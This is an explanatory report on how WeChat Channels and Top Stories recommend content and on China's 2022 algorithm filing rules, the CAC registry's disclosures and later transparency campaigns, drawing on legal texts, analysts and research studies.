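# The WeChat Channels recommendation algorithm and China's 2022 algorithm registry

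## WeChat's feeds and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

WeChat Channels (视频号) is the short-video and livestream feed inside WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese internet company Tencent. It uses algorithms to choose what each viewer sees. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required companies to file information about such algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC published its first list of these filings, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*, on 12 August 2022. None of its 30 entries is for Channels. Tencent has two entries, one for WeChat Top Stories (看一看), a separate WeChat feed of articles and videos, and one for the ranking of headlines in the Tencent News app. The list therefore does not describe how Channels recommends videos, and the Top Stories entry cannot be used as a description of Channels.

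Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) described the 30 algorithms as belonging to some of the country's most popular apps, including Tencent's WeChat. This is correct but incomplete. The CAC's table lists the product only as "WeChat (app)", and only the algorithm's name shows that the entry is for Top Stories, so it is easy to confuse which part of WeChat the entry covers.

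### The app and its two feeds

Tencent released WeChat, called Weixin (微信) in mainland China, as a messaging app in January 2011. Over the next decade it added Moments, where people post for their friends; Official Accounts, which publish articles; and Mini Programs, small applications that open inside WeChat. Tencent listed all three among the app's main parts in its results for 2020. Users already shared personal videos in Moments and chats, but Channels let them publish videos to everyone.

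Tencent's *Weixin Channels Saw Robust Growth in 2022* (2023) dates the start of internal testing to 21 January 2020. The WeChat team announced the test a day later, according to CnTechPost's *WeChat announces testing for Video Account* (2020), and a post could then hold a video of up to one minute or as many as nine images. Earlier that month, WeChat's creator, Allen Zhang, had said that the app had always meant to explore short content. English-language sources from these years often call the product "Video Account" or "Video Accounts", which are more literal translations of its Chinese name, 视频号. By early 2023 Tencent had added longer videos, livestreams and livestream shopping.

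Huang and Schneider (2019) presented Top Stories, an older feed, to English readers as a new feature in *China Business Corner* in January 2019. They drew on a Chinese article from December 2018 that described it as WeChat's chance to compete with ByteDance, the company behind the short-video app Douyin. Until then, they wrote, WeChat had shown content in chronological order and had done little to prioritize a user's closest friends. Top Stories works partly through those friends. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (2021), a study of the feed's data, explains that opening an article is private, while pressing the "Wow" button under it shows the endorsement only to the reader's direct contacts. The study calls the result a "friend-enhanced recommendation engine".

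Users reach both Channels and Top Stories from WeChat's Discover tab. The Channels button sits just below the one for Moments, and a red dot signals new activity by friends, according to KrASIA's *Still in beta-mode but with 200 million users*. WeChat's *Managing Your Weixin Services*, a help page for users of the international version, lists Channels and Top Stories as separate services, each of which users can turn off in the Discover tab's settings. Turning one off hides the feed and, after a period, clears the data that the service holds on the user. Both services run from mainland China, and people with an international WeChat account have to opt in to use them, according to WeChat's *What are Weixin Services*.

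A recommendation algorithm uses a service's data about a person, such as past clicks, viewing time, age or location, to estimate how likely that person is to watch, like or buy each item. The service then shows the items with the highest estimates. A Chinese commentary on the new rules, translated by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares this to seeing a die come up six twenty times in a row, after which any sensible person would expect another six.

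### How the rules came about

The CAC released a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Under the draft, as translated in *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the CAC alone would administer the rules. Three more bodies joined it in the final version: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law. The heads of all four signed the final version on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. *Translation*, by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), translates the full title as the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions). They are a departmental rule, which ranks below national laws and State Council regulations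 in the Chinese legal order.

The CAC's official explanation, as quoted in another commentary in the CSIS series, lists ideological security alongside social fairness and the rights of internet users as reasons for the rules. Article 8 protects consumers by forbidding models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 11 requires providers to give prominent positions, such as front pages and trending-search lists, to information in line with "mainstream value orientations", and to have a mechanism for manual intervention. A Chinese feed that follows the rules therefore cannot rank everything by predicted interest alone, and anyone inferring how it works from what it shows has to allow for that.

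### Five kinds of algorithm

Article 2 applies the 2022 Provisions to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. The term covers five categories, not only feeds, but Article 2 doesn't define them. The definitions below follow *AI合规实务文章系列(一)——企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a practical guide to filing by two Chinese lawyers, Wang and Yang. The examples come from the August 2022 list.

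| Category | What the algorithm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis (生成合成类) | Creates or edits text, images, sound or video | The short-video app Kuaishou restyles users' pictures and clips |
| Personalised push (个性化推送类) | Chooses content for each user from data on that user's attributes or behaviour | Douyin recommends videos |
| Ranking and selection (排序精选类) | Sets or adjusts the order of content | The microblog Weibo orders its trending topics |
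| Search and filtering (检索过滤类) | Matches content to a query, or screens it against set conditions | Baidu returns web pages for a search |
| Dispatch and decision (调度决策类) | Matches supply with demand, plans routes | The delivery company Meituan assigns orders to riders |

Top Stories is listed under personalised push and Tencent News under ranking and selection. Channels would most naturally belong under personalised push. Tencent reported that views of Channels videos "based on AI recommendations" rose by more than 400% in 2022, and the comparable feeds of Douyin and Kuaishou are listed under personalised push.

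### Duties towards users

Article 12 comes closest to requiring an open ranking system, but it only encourages providers to make their rules for searching, ranking, selecting and displaying content more transparent and easier to explain. The draft made this a duty, with "shall" in place of "are encouraged to", and a provider who ignored it risked a fine. The final text also dropped the penalty, as neither of its clauses on breaches lists Article 12. The same article mentions two techniques. Toner and colleagues translate the first as "content de-weighting", but the term in the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is 内容去重, which means removing duplicates. (The character 重 can mean either "weight" or "repeat".) The second is scattering items so that similar ones do not appear together. Neither gives the user any information about why an item appeared.

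There is also a technical limit to how much a provider can explain. In the simplest models, the CSIS commentary notes, each piece of information about a user has a visible weight, so an auditor can trace a recommendation back to the facts that produced it. Deep learning models, which have many layers of calculation, are harder to interpret, and even their own engineers often cannot tell why they work. The commentator hoped the rules would push companies towards models that people can audit, but doubted that regulators could easily check whether an audit had taken place, because the effects of a recommendation system show up only in statistics over long periods.

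Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation, and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". The word "main" was not in the draft. The article does not specify how much detail is enough, so a provider could plausibly comply with a few general paragraphs that don't mention how likes are weighted against comments.

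Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions requires providers to offer either a version of the service that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. When a user switches it off, the provider must stop immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags used to target recommendations to their personal characteristics. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation. The draft went further on this point, giving users a right to demand both an explanation and a remedy. But the final text is stricter about the off switch, since it sets its own fine for breaches of that duty, which the draft left to whatever other laws might apply.

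Companies complied grudgingly. Li (2022) wrote in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, a comment piece in the state newspaper China Daily, that a number of apps had a switch for turning off personalisation by 15 March 2022, but that most had buried it in their privacy and advertising settings. An IT professional whose commentary CSIS translated went looking for these switches and needed some time to find them. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, one page of the app showed no more than three new items a day after the commentator turned personalisation off, though this was one person's rough count on one app. The commentator suspected companies of making the unpersonalised service poor so that people would turn personalisation back on, and suggested requiring users' express permission first, as European data protection law does. Neither writer singled out WeChat. For Channels users,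 hiding the whole feed from the Discover tab is a much blunter choice than continuing to watch it without personalisation.

### Who must file, and what

Article 24 requires providers to file only if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that the 2022 Provisions leave undefined. The CAC had used it before, in rules of November 2018 that oblige certain online services to assess their own security. Creemers (2018), in *Translation*, gives the definition from Article 2 of those rules, which has two parts. The first lists services, including short videos, online streaming, group chats, public accounts and mini-apps, as well as older forms such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. The second covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to take part in a particular activity.

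Channels meets this test as both a short-video service and a livestreaming service. Its audience size and any political content are irrelevant, because the first half of the definition depends only on the type of service. The 2018 rules define the phrase for their own purposes, so applying that definition to the filing duty is an interpretation. Wang and Yang apply it without hesitation. They add that, in their experience, the authorities read the phrase broadly, and that a company offering the public any kind of information service should assume it may be covered.

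A provider under the duty has ten working days from the start of the service to submit its filing through the CAC's online system. The filing consists of:

- the provider's name, the form of the service and the field in which the provider uses the algorithm;
- the type of algorithm;
- a report in which the provider assesses its own algorithm;
- the content that the provider proposes to make public.

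The regulator receives the self-assessment, while the public receives a separate text that the company has drafted for publication. If any of the filed information changes, the provider has ten working days to update it.

Article 25 then gives the authorities 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, they must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the filing information. If not, they must refuse and explain why. Completeness is the article's only test, so a filing number does not show that officials have examined and approved the algorithm. They can examine it separately, through the security assessments and inspections in Articles 27 and 28. Article 26 requires providers to display the number prominently on their website or app, with a link to the published information.

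Channels had been running for two years when the 2022 Provisions took effect, and the Provisions contain no transitional clause for existing services. If the ten-day filing period ran from 1 March 2022, it ended in the middle of that month. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* notes that the August list was a first instalment, which the CAC intended to keep updating. A company may also have filed well before the CAC published its filing, so the August list does not show that Tencent missed the deadline for Channels.

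Article 31 applies when a provider fails to file, or breaches the duties in Articles 16 and 17, and no other law or regulation covers the violation. The authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the violation by a set date. If the provider refuses, or the case is grave, they order it to suspend updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The draft had set the range at 5,000 to 30,000. The maximum fine, roughly US$15,000, is trivial for a company of Tencent's size. Suspension is the greater threat, because a video feed without new videos soon loses its audience. Article 33 sets the same fine for grave cases in which a provider obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false material, and the authorities also cancel the filing. Wang and Yang also warn of removal from app stores, though the cases they cite concern generative AI apps,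 and they can only infer that a missing filing was the cause.

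## What the August 2022 list disclosed and how analysts judged it

The CAC's table, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*, has eight columns: a running number, the algorithm's name, its category, the company that filed it, the product, the main use, the filing number and remarks. The remarks column is blank, so the only information about how each algorithm works is one sentence in the "main use" column. Personalised push accounts for 17 of the 30 entries, search and filtering for four, ranking and selection for four, dispatch for three and generation for two. The law firm Linklaters counted 24 companies, whose algorithms ran in 37 apps, 11 websites and four mini programs. Several of the 24 are subsidiaries of the e-commerce group Alibaba.

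### Tencent's two entries

Tencent's entries are the last two in the table. Translated field by field, they are as follows.

| Field | Entry 29 | Entry 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | WeChat Top Stories personalised push algorithm (微信看一看个性化推送算法) | Tencent News headline ranking algorithm (腾讯新闻要闻排序算法) |
| Category | Personalised push | Ranking and selection |
| Company | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Company Limited | The same |
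| Product | WeChat (app) | Tencent News (app) |
| Main use | Recommends articles and videos that may interest the user, from data such as browsing records, followed official accounts and "Wow" (在看) content | Selects high-quality news for the headlines section and ranks it through intervention strategies |
| Filing number | 440305295988702220015 | 440305295988703220011 |
| Remarks | Blank | Blank |

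The words "such as" (等) leave the list of inputs for Top Stories open. The phrase for the third input, 用户在看内容, is ambiguous because Chinese does not mark the plural here. It could mean items that this user has endorsed, which would be another sign of the user's taste. It could also mean items that other users have endorsed, which would bring in the friends whose "Wows" the feed displays, although the entry does not mention friends.

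The entry also does not give the source of the videos. If Top Stories showed videos from Channels, the filed algorithm may have chosen them, but the entry does not establish whether it did.

The Tencent News entry is the only one of the 30 that mentions intervention, and it names no user data. This may mean intervention by editors, which would fit the duty in the 2022 Provisions to allow for manual intervention, but the entry's word "strategies" could equally refer to automatic rules.

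Reuters and the South China Morning Post named WeChat but not Top Stories. Tech Monitor quoted the line about Top Stories as a description of the personalised push algorithm "for WeChat".

The entry does not disclose enough to predict what Top Stories would show next. It does not say how much a "Wow" counts relative to a click, or what the model is designed to maximise, which could be users opening an article, finishing it or coming back the next day. Two feeds with the same inputs but different targets would soon look quite different. The entry also omits the type of model, its training data and any test results.

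The entries for Douyin and Kuaishou have the same gaps. Douyin's entry, which also covers ByteDance's news app Toutiao and its video app Xigua, lists clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. Kuaishou's lists browsing habits, recent interests, long-term interests and current popularity. The two are hard to compare because Douyin named raw signals, while Kuaishou mostly named information that a model derives from such signals. Leaving a signal out of an entry also doesn't necessarily mean that the platform doesn't use it. Douyin's entry omits the accounts a user follows, but the longer text that Douyin filed for the public includes them.

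### Looking for a Channels filing

The CAC later published more filings, including a list of 39 algorithms from April 2023 recorded by Digital Policy Alert. The total number of lists is uncertain. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a legal critique of the registry, counts three, while the video service iQIYI, in *爱奇艺算法备案情况公示*, cites the April 2023 list as attachment 4. Searches found no filing that names Channels, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a filing could be searchable in the registry even if no news outlet or company page mentions it.

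In the August list, the fifteenth digit of each filing number matches the algorithm's category (2 for personalised push, 3 for ranking) and the next two match the year. The three after that look like a serial number within each company and category, since Baidu's two search-and-filtering entries have 001 and 002. If so, Top Stories was the first personalised push algorithm that Tencent's Shenzhen subsidiary filed in 2022, and a second one that year would have 002 in the same place. The August list did not include all of that year's filings. The video site Youku gives its search algorithm a 2022 number in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, and that algorithm is not among the 30.

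### The longer public text and the Weibo formula

Each line in the table has a longer public text behind it. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this text as usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Some companies put similar text on their own sites, which adds some detail. For example, the August list mentions Youku's use of viewers' "basic information", and Youku's notice specifies sex, age and region. iQIYI's notice describes a model that estimates how likely a user is to click, followed by filtering, diversity controls and manual rules.

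Douyin's text is more detailed. The newsletter Pekingnology's translation, *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, describes a deep learning model that uses a person's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to interact with an item. Douyin then sorts the candidates, spreads similar ones apart and applies "intervention" before showing them. Each batch includes some content from categories the user has seldom watched and some random content, but Douyin does not say how much of either.

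Sheehan and Du found the public filings "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". Their example is Weibo's hot-search list, which ranks trending topics. According to the filing, Weibo adds up search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". They wrote that an outsider could have guessed this.

The formula looks precise, but a worked case shows how little it commits Weibo to. Suppose that two topics compete for first place, with these invented figures:

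| | Celebrity wedding | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Search popularity | 800 | 300 |
| Discussion popularity | 200 | 400 |
| Dissemination popularity | 200 | 300 |
| Sum | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Interaction rate | 5% | 8% |
| Score if the coefficient is 1 plus the rate | 1,260 | 1,080 |
| Score if the coefficient is the rate itself | 60 | 80 |

The wedding ranks higher on the first reading and the flood on the second, and both readings fit Weibo's description. The ranking depends just as much on the units. If Weibo counted each person's searches only once, and this halved both search figures, the sums would be 800 for the wedding and 850 for the flood, and the flood would rank higher on both readings. Someone who watched the real list all day could fit the formula to almost any order afterwards, but could not use it to predict the next one.

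Because the formula's terms are undefined, Weibo could also make decisions that have little to do with popularity without changing the formula's wording. According to Guangming Online's *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025), Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, told an industry forum in March 2025 that the company had begun a scheme with media outlets in 2024 to get more "positive energy" topics onto the hot-search list and give them extra traffic.

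Sheehan and Du's verdict fits Weibo's text better than Douyin's, which at least describes a sequence of steps. But neither text contains a number that an outsider could check.

### What companies file in private

The registry's user manual, published in February 2022, shows the online form that companies fill in, and Pekingnology went through it screen by screen. A company first enters its details, including its monthly active users, and describes the product's functions in fewer than 500 characters. It then enters the algorithm's name, type, launch date and version number, and uploads the security self-assessment and the text for the public, each in a file of up to 20 megabytes.

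A further page, "detailed attributes", asks for:

- a description of the algorithm in up to 200 characters;
- the setting in which the company uses it, chosen from a menu;
- whether the inputs include biometric data or identity information;
- the names and descriptions of the training data sets, both open-source and in-house.

The manual also mentions sections on "algorithm strategy" and on risks and their prevention, but has no pictures of them.

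The two readings of the manual differ on whether companies must name the data sets. Sheehan and Du treat this as a requirement, and the names as one of the main things the public versions leave out. Pekingnology describes that part of the form as optional. The difference matters because the data sets are the most technical item on the pages the manual shows.

Less is known about the self-assessment. Sheehan and Du suspect that "security" here includes control over public expression, since one of the 30 entries is a Baidu system that finds and deals with illegal content, but they say it could also cover misuse of generative AI or attacks on the model. In *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government lists two further documents, a signed commitment and a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. According to Liu Tianlong, companies must also name a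 person responsible for algorithm security and set up a dedicated body and emergency procedures. Much of the private filing thus concerns how the company is organised rather than why a particular video reached a particular viewer.

### Whether regulators gained access to the algorithms

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, called the August list "quite monumental" because, as far as Xu knew, no major regulator had previously gained access to the algorithms behind its country's tech products. Xu argued that, since ByteDance shares its recommendation technology across its apps, a regulator with Douyin's algorithm would in effect have TikTok's too. But Bloomberg's report, which ran as Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), noted that the list contained no code and that it was unclear how much software the companies had revealed in private.

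The manual is evidence against Xu's reading. It shows short text boxes, menus and document uploads, but no field for code. Twenty megabytes is also far too small for the trained recommendation models that such feeds use. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry does not appear to give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, and wrote that further reporting supported this. They also cited an account of a meeting at which ByteDance employees used metaphors and simplified language to explain themselves to CAC officials, who may lack the expertise to use code even if they had it. Pekingnology was blunter in its subtitle, "Not as sexy as the headlines sound". Officials could still have obtained code in some other way, such as through an inspection, but the list is not evidence that they did.

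Xu's analysis of what was missing from the list was stronger. Xu pointed out in Interconnected that the ride-hailing company Didi, the retailers JD.com and Pinduoduo, and the video site Bilibili were missing, although direct competitors or close equivalents had filed. Xu also noticed that Tencent's workplace messaging app, WeCom, was missing, but did not notice that Channels was too.

Linklaters was puzzled by some of the entries. The duty to file covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, yet the list includes job recommendations, food delivery, the speech-to-text function of Alibaba's office app DingTalk and a stock-trading app's content feed. The firm suggested that either companies were eager to show that they complied, or provincial offices of the CAC were reading the duty broadly when they advised companies. Under either explanation, it is unlikely that Channels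 was missing because of doubt about whether the rules applied.

### The legal critique and the case for a first step

Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal nature of a filing. Liu Tianlong sets out four theories: a filing could be a licence that the algorithm needs before it can go to market, an official confirmation on which others can rely, a notification that gives the government information, or a "factual act", a record-keeping step with no legal effect of its own. Liu favours the last because officials check only the form of the papers. On that view, the company remains fully answerable for what the algorithm does.

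Liu also complains that companies answer the same general questions about every algorithm, whatever its risk, and decide for themselves what to publish. They therefore disclose little, and what they disclose is of little use to people who want to know whether an algorithm affects their rights. Liu's remedy, strict review and approval in advance, is harder to accept. It comes close to a licence, and Liu rejects the licence theory partly because a barrier to entry would hold back technology.

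Sheehan and Du criticize the public filings but make the best case for the registry. Before it existed, they argue, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They say even basic information helps the CAC see where to ask for more, and the registry gives it a structure for making those demands. They compare this with China's early efforts to control the internet and social media, which looked clumsy and which observers often dismissed as futile until the government had learned enough to tighten its control. The benefit they describe is to the state. On their account, the government decides what counts as a risk and does not invite the public to judge whether an algorithm is biased.

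Later events support part of the argument. In 2023 the CAC extended the filing requirement to generative AI services, and by April 2024 it had published 940 filings for "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media), by Liu Tianlong's count. The registry's coverage therefore grew considerably, but there is less sign that its disclosures became more detailed, since Liu still described the required information as superficial in 2025.

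### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

More detailed disclosure came through a separate campaign on "typical problems" with platform algorithms. The four bodies behind the 2022 Provisions announced it in a notice on 12 November 2024, and it was to run until 14 February 2025, according to the lawyer Cai Ming in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists among its targets the manipulation of trending topics, higher prices for loyal customers and "information cocoons", feeds that narrow until a user sees only more of the same. An accompanying checklist directed platforms to check for cocoons by looking at how users choose their interests, how they manage the tags attached to them and whether measures against addiction work.

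Douyin responded most visibly, announcing ten transparency measures in January 2025. EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025), whose headline confuses Douyin with its sister app TikTok, reported that Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, launched a website on its algorithm and content rules on 30 March. Liu Chang, a Douyin engineer, explained that neural networks directly estimate how likely each user is to take actions such as finishing or liking each video, and that Douyin shows the videos with the highest probabilities. Liu said the system hardly relies on matching labels on videos with labels on users. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, a report for the financial newspaper Securities Times, presented this as one of several counterintuitive revelations.

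Douyin's 2022 public filing had already described a model that estimates the probability of interaction, so the engineer's account added little beyond the point about labels and, later, the names of some components. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* (2026) describes, in the tone of a company announcement, an interactive demonstration of a "two-tower" model. One network turns the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for the video, and the closeness of the two lists gives the match. Visitors can also move a slider that adds random variation. Neither the engineer's account nor the description of the demonstration gives the weight of a like relative to a completed view.

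Whether this is enough depends on what transparency is for. In a newspaper commentary, Zhao (2025) defends a limited kind, arguing that drivers need not know how to build an engine but have a right to know how safe a car is and how much fuel it uses. The comparison is good, and it sets a higher standard than Zhao seems to intend. People other than the manufacturer can measure fuel consumption, but Douyin's account gives no figure that outsiders could measure in the same way. Wang Xiaowei reports a similar complaint that some platforms' disclosures are disguised publicity, listing improvements but omitting core rules, with no third party to vouch for them.

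On 22 May 2025 the CAC reported some results from the campaign but also continuing problems, including poor-quality recommended content, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). In August Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms under its supervision to publish the rationale, aims and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi, as MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reported, and the regulator posted the results on its official WeChat account. By May 2026 the CAC had moved on to shopping, travel and delivery services, where 14 platforms made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026).

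Little of this material concerns Tencent. *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (China Daily, 2025) reports that a Tencent executive spoke about algorithms at the forum where Douyin launched its website, but Wang Xiaowei's survey of platforms that had become more open about their algorithms does not mention the company. Tencent's absence from the Beijing batch means little, because it filed its algorithms through a Shenzhen subsidiary. Youku and iQIYI publish notices explaining how they rank content, but searches turned up no such notice from Tencent for Channels or Top Stories. One may exist inside the app, since the 2022 Provisions require Tencent to make the basic principles public.

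## How WeChat's feeds choose and rank content

Research papers, a talk by WeChat's creator, Allen Zhang, and stockbrokers' reports fill some of the gaps that the registry left. A paper on a field experiment describes how the Top Stories feed selects articles and what its model is designed to maximise. For Channels, most of the technical detail is about advertisements. Outsiders have learned about its ordinary videos from a set of released viewing logs, a few remarks by Zhang and analysts who scrolled through the feed themselves.

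### From a large pool to an ordered feed

A feed cannot run its most detailed model on millions of items every time someone opens the app, so engineers split the work into steps. A fast step picks a small set of candidates. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, a formula turns those predictions into a score, and a last step adjusts the order, for example by moving similar items apart. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions industrial systems with separate stages for scoring, calibration and reranking.

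*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports that the system behind the machine recommendations in Top Stories selects a small subset of articles from a larger pool, then ranks them by "relevance scores". It uses deep neural networks and collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories chose. The system is designed to increase clicks, likes and retention (the share of users who come back), while showing some unfamiliar content to learn what else the user might like. This partly fills a gap in the August 2022 registry entry for Top Stories, which lists the algorithm's inputs but not its target. The paper's description accompanies an experiment from January 2022, and it probably fits the algorithm that Tencent filed later that year.

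The candidate step for Channels is documented only for advertisements. *LFM4Ads* (2025), a Tencent paper, reports a standalone model that retrieves ads for Channels. Across Tencent's wider advertising platform, other models predict clicks, actions such as purchases, and a customer's long-term value.

The evidence on ordinary videos is much thinner. In *小步快跑，微信视频号不是短视频*, a report for the broker Orient Securities, Xiang, Li and Wu (2021) inferred from their own viewing that the recommended tab took account of likes, comments, forwards and how often people finished a video. They also thought it boosted the most popular videos less than Douyin did. They acknowledged that they could not find out how the algorithm worked, and viewers cannot see which signal led to a video being recommended.

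Even a complete list of signals would not be enough to work out how videos are ranked, because the score also depends on the weight given to each signal. In an invented example, a model estimates that a user has a 60% chance of finishing video A, a 2% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of forwarding it. The chances for video B are 40%, 5% and 3%. If finishing counts for 1 point, a like for 2 and a forward for 3, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.59. If a like instead counts for 5 and a forward for 10, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.95, so B ranks higher. Huang and colleagues give no weights for Top Stories, and the brokers could only guess at the signals for Channels.

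The brokers noticed some adjustments to the final order in the other two tabs of Channels. The tab for followed accounts showed the newest videos first, but added other recent posts from accounts that posted often. The friends tab began with videos that contacts had recently liked, saved or watched, and added other recent likes from contacts who liked many videos. The brokers described nothing similar for the recommended tab. Channels may well remove duplicates and space out similar videos there, as the 2022 Provisions encourage, but this is inferred from what Douyin, a competitor, says it does.

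### Friends and machines

Friend recommendation can work without predicting the user's taste. According to Huang and colleagues, Top Stories ranks the articles that friends have endorsed with a "Wow" solely by when they were shared, latest first, and shows the friends' names. Users can therefore see exactly why an article is there, which they can't with machine recommendation. The drawback is that friends share only a limited number of articles, while a machine can always find another.

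*Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* presents a model that predicts a user's clicks and "Wows" from the user's social connections. Users whose active friends formed a larger number of unconnected groups were less likely to press "Wow" but more likely to click. A plausible reason is that clicks are private, while a "Wow" is visible to all of those groups at once. The study found a correlation but did not test this explanation.

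Shi and Xin (2021), in *腾讯专题：微信的本质价值是分发*, a report for Dongxing Securities, write that Channels began mainly with machine recommendation and met a lukewarm response. Xiang and colleagues write instead that the launch version already relied on friends. A redesign in June 2020 split Channels into tabs for followed accounts, videos that friends had liked, popular videos and nearby content, with the friends tab as the default. A speaker on Pandaily's *Livecast #1* understood the popular tab to be purely algorithmic, unaffected by friends or by the accounts a user follows. In December 2020 this tab, by then called "recommended", began showing one video at a time, full screen. The Orient Securities analysts attribute the change to a richer supply of videos and better guesses about what each user would like, which the new format needed because a wrong guess fills the whole screen.

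In a talk in January 2021, Zhang said the real change came in May 2020, when the team began to focus on videos that a user's contacts had liked. Zhang argued that friends' recommendations were much more convincing than machine recommendations, "at least at the early stage". He Wei (2021), in the China Daily report *Short video sector ready for next breakout*, quotes Zhang as putting the ratio of content liked by friends to machine-recommended content at two to one, and the ideal ratio at one to five. So Zhang saw friends as the way to get Channels started and expected machines to recommend most of the content later.

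Not all the brokers' figures agree with this. Citing the same talk, Shi and Xin report that users who followed any accounts watched videos in the followed, friends and recommended tabs in the ratio 1:2:9. (The report prints the 9 as 91, but the last digit appears to be a footnote mark.) By that count, the recommended tab already supplied more than four times as many plays as the friends tab. The two ratios could both be right if they cover different users, but the gap is large, and one report may mistakenly give a target as a current figure. In their report of 23 January 2021, Xiang and colleagues discuss what would follow if the split were 1:2:10. They do not attribute this split to Zhang, but it has the same 1:5 ratio between friends and recommendations, so the target is better supported than the figure for what users were watching at the time.

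Shi and Xin also explain why algorithmic recommendation would prevail in Channels but not elsewhere in WeChat. Official Accounts also spread through friends at first, but by January 2020, 58% of their reads came from subscribers. The analysts argue that readers of long articles look for quality and find it by choosing whom to follow. People watching short videos mostly want entertainment, whoever made or liked the video, and they argue that an algorithm with enough viewing data can supply that more efficiently. The sharp rise in AI-recommended views that Tencent reported for 2022 fits this explanation.

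### A field experiment on Top Stories

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods in Top Stories from 14 to 27 January 2022. They randomly assigned 2,141,267 users to three groups of about 714,000 each. One group received articles chosen by the algorithm. Another received articles shared by friends, with the friends' names shown. The third also received articles shared by friends, but with the names hidden, so the researchers could separate the effect of a friend's choice from the effect of seeing who made it.

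They wanted to know which method led people to new topics. WeChat staff sort articles under 60 tags, and an article counted as new to a user if its main tag did not appear among the articles that the user had clicked in the previous month. The study also measured how evenly a user's clicks were spread, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of clicks that went to topic i. If all ten of a user's clicks went to sport, H is 0. If five went to sport and five to education, H is 0.69 with natural logarithms. An article adds diversity if clicking on it would raise H.

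Articles recommended by friends whose names were hidden were 1.31% more likely to be on a new topic than articles the algorithm recommended. But among the articles people clicked, the algorithm's were 2.82% more likely to be on a new topic. Showing the friends' names raised the share of new topics among clicked articles by only 0.68%. The entropy measure showed the same pattern.

Users in all three groups preferred familiar topics. After adjusting for the article's position, its popularity and differences between users, the odds of a click on a new topic were about half those for a familiar one. Machine recommendation weakened this preference slightly, though more than friends' names did.

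Huang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea that algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles", but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The algorithm showed people fewer new topics than friends' articles did, which supports the part of the complaint about the feed itself, though the study didn't compare it with an unpersonalised feed. Topics are also a poor guide to viewpoints, since two articles that take opposite sides on a religious question may carry the same tag, and the second would then not count as new. Two weeks is also a short time in which to see anyone's interests narrow.

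The groups were also less distinct than intended, because the app showed machine recommendations when friends' articles ran out. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of the machine's effect as lower bounds. Tencent took part in the research, two of the three researchers list its WeChat business group as an affiliation, and a non-disclosure agreement restricts the data. Even so, the randomisation and large sample make the study much stronger evidence about Top Stories than anything in the registry.

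The experiment is weaker evidence about Channels because it covered only articles, which a user opens after reading a headline. Channels starts playing a video without a click, so a system has to infer interest from what the user does next.

### The 2021 logs and the trouble with watch time

Tencent released a sample of Channels logs for a contest, the WeChat Big Data Challenge 2021. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes two weeks of this data, with 7,310,108 interactions between 20,000 users and 96,418 videos, or about 26 per user per day. The logs cover at most one in 260 of the possible user-video pairs, so a recommendation model has to estimate the rest.

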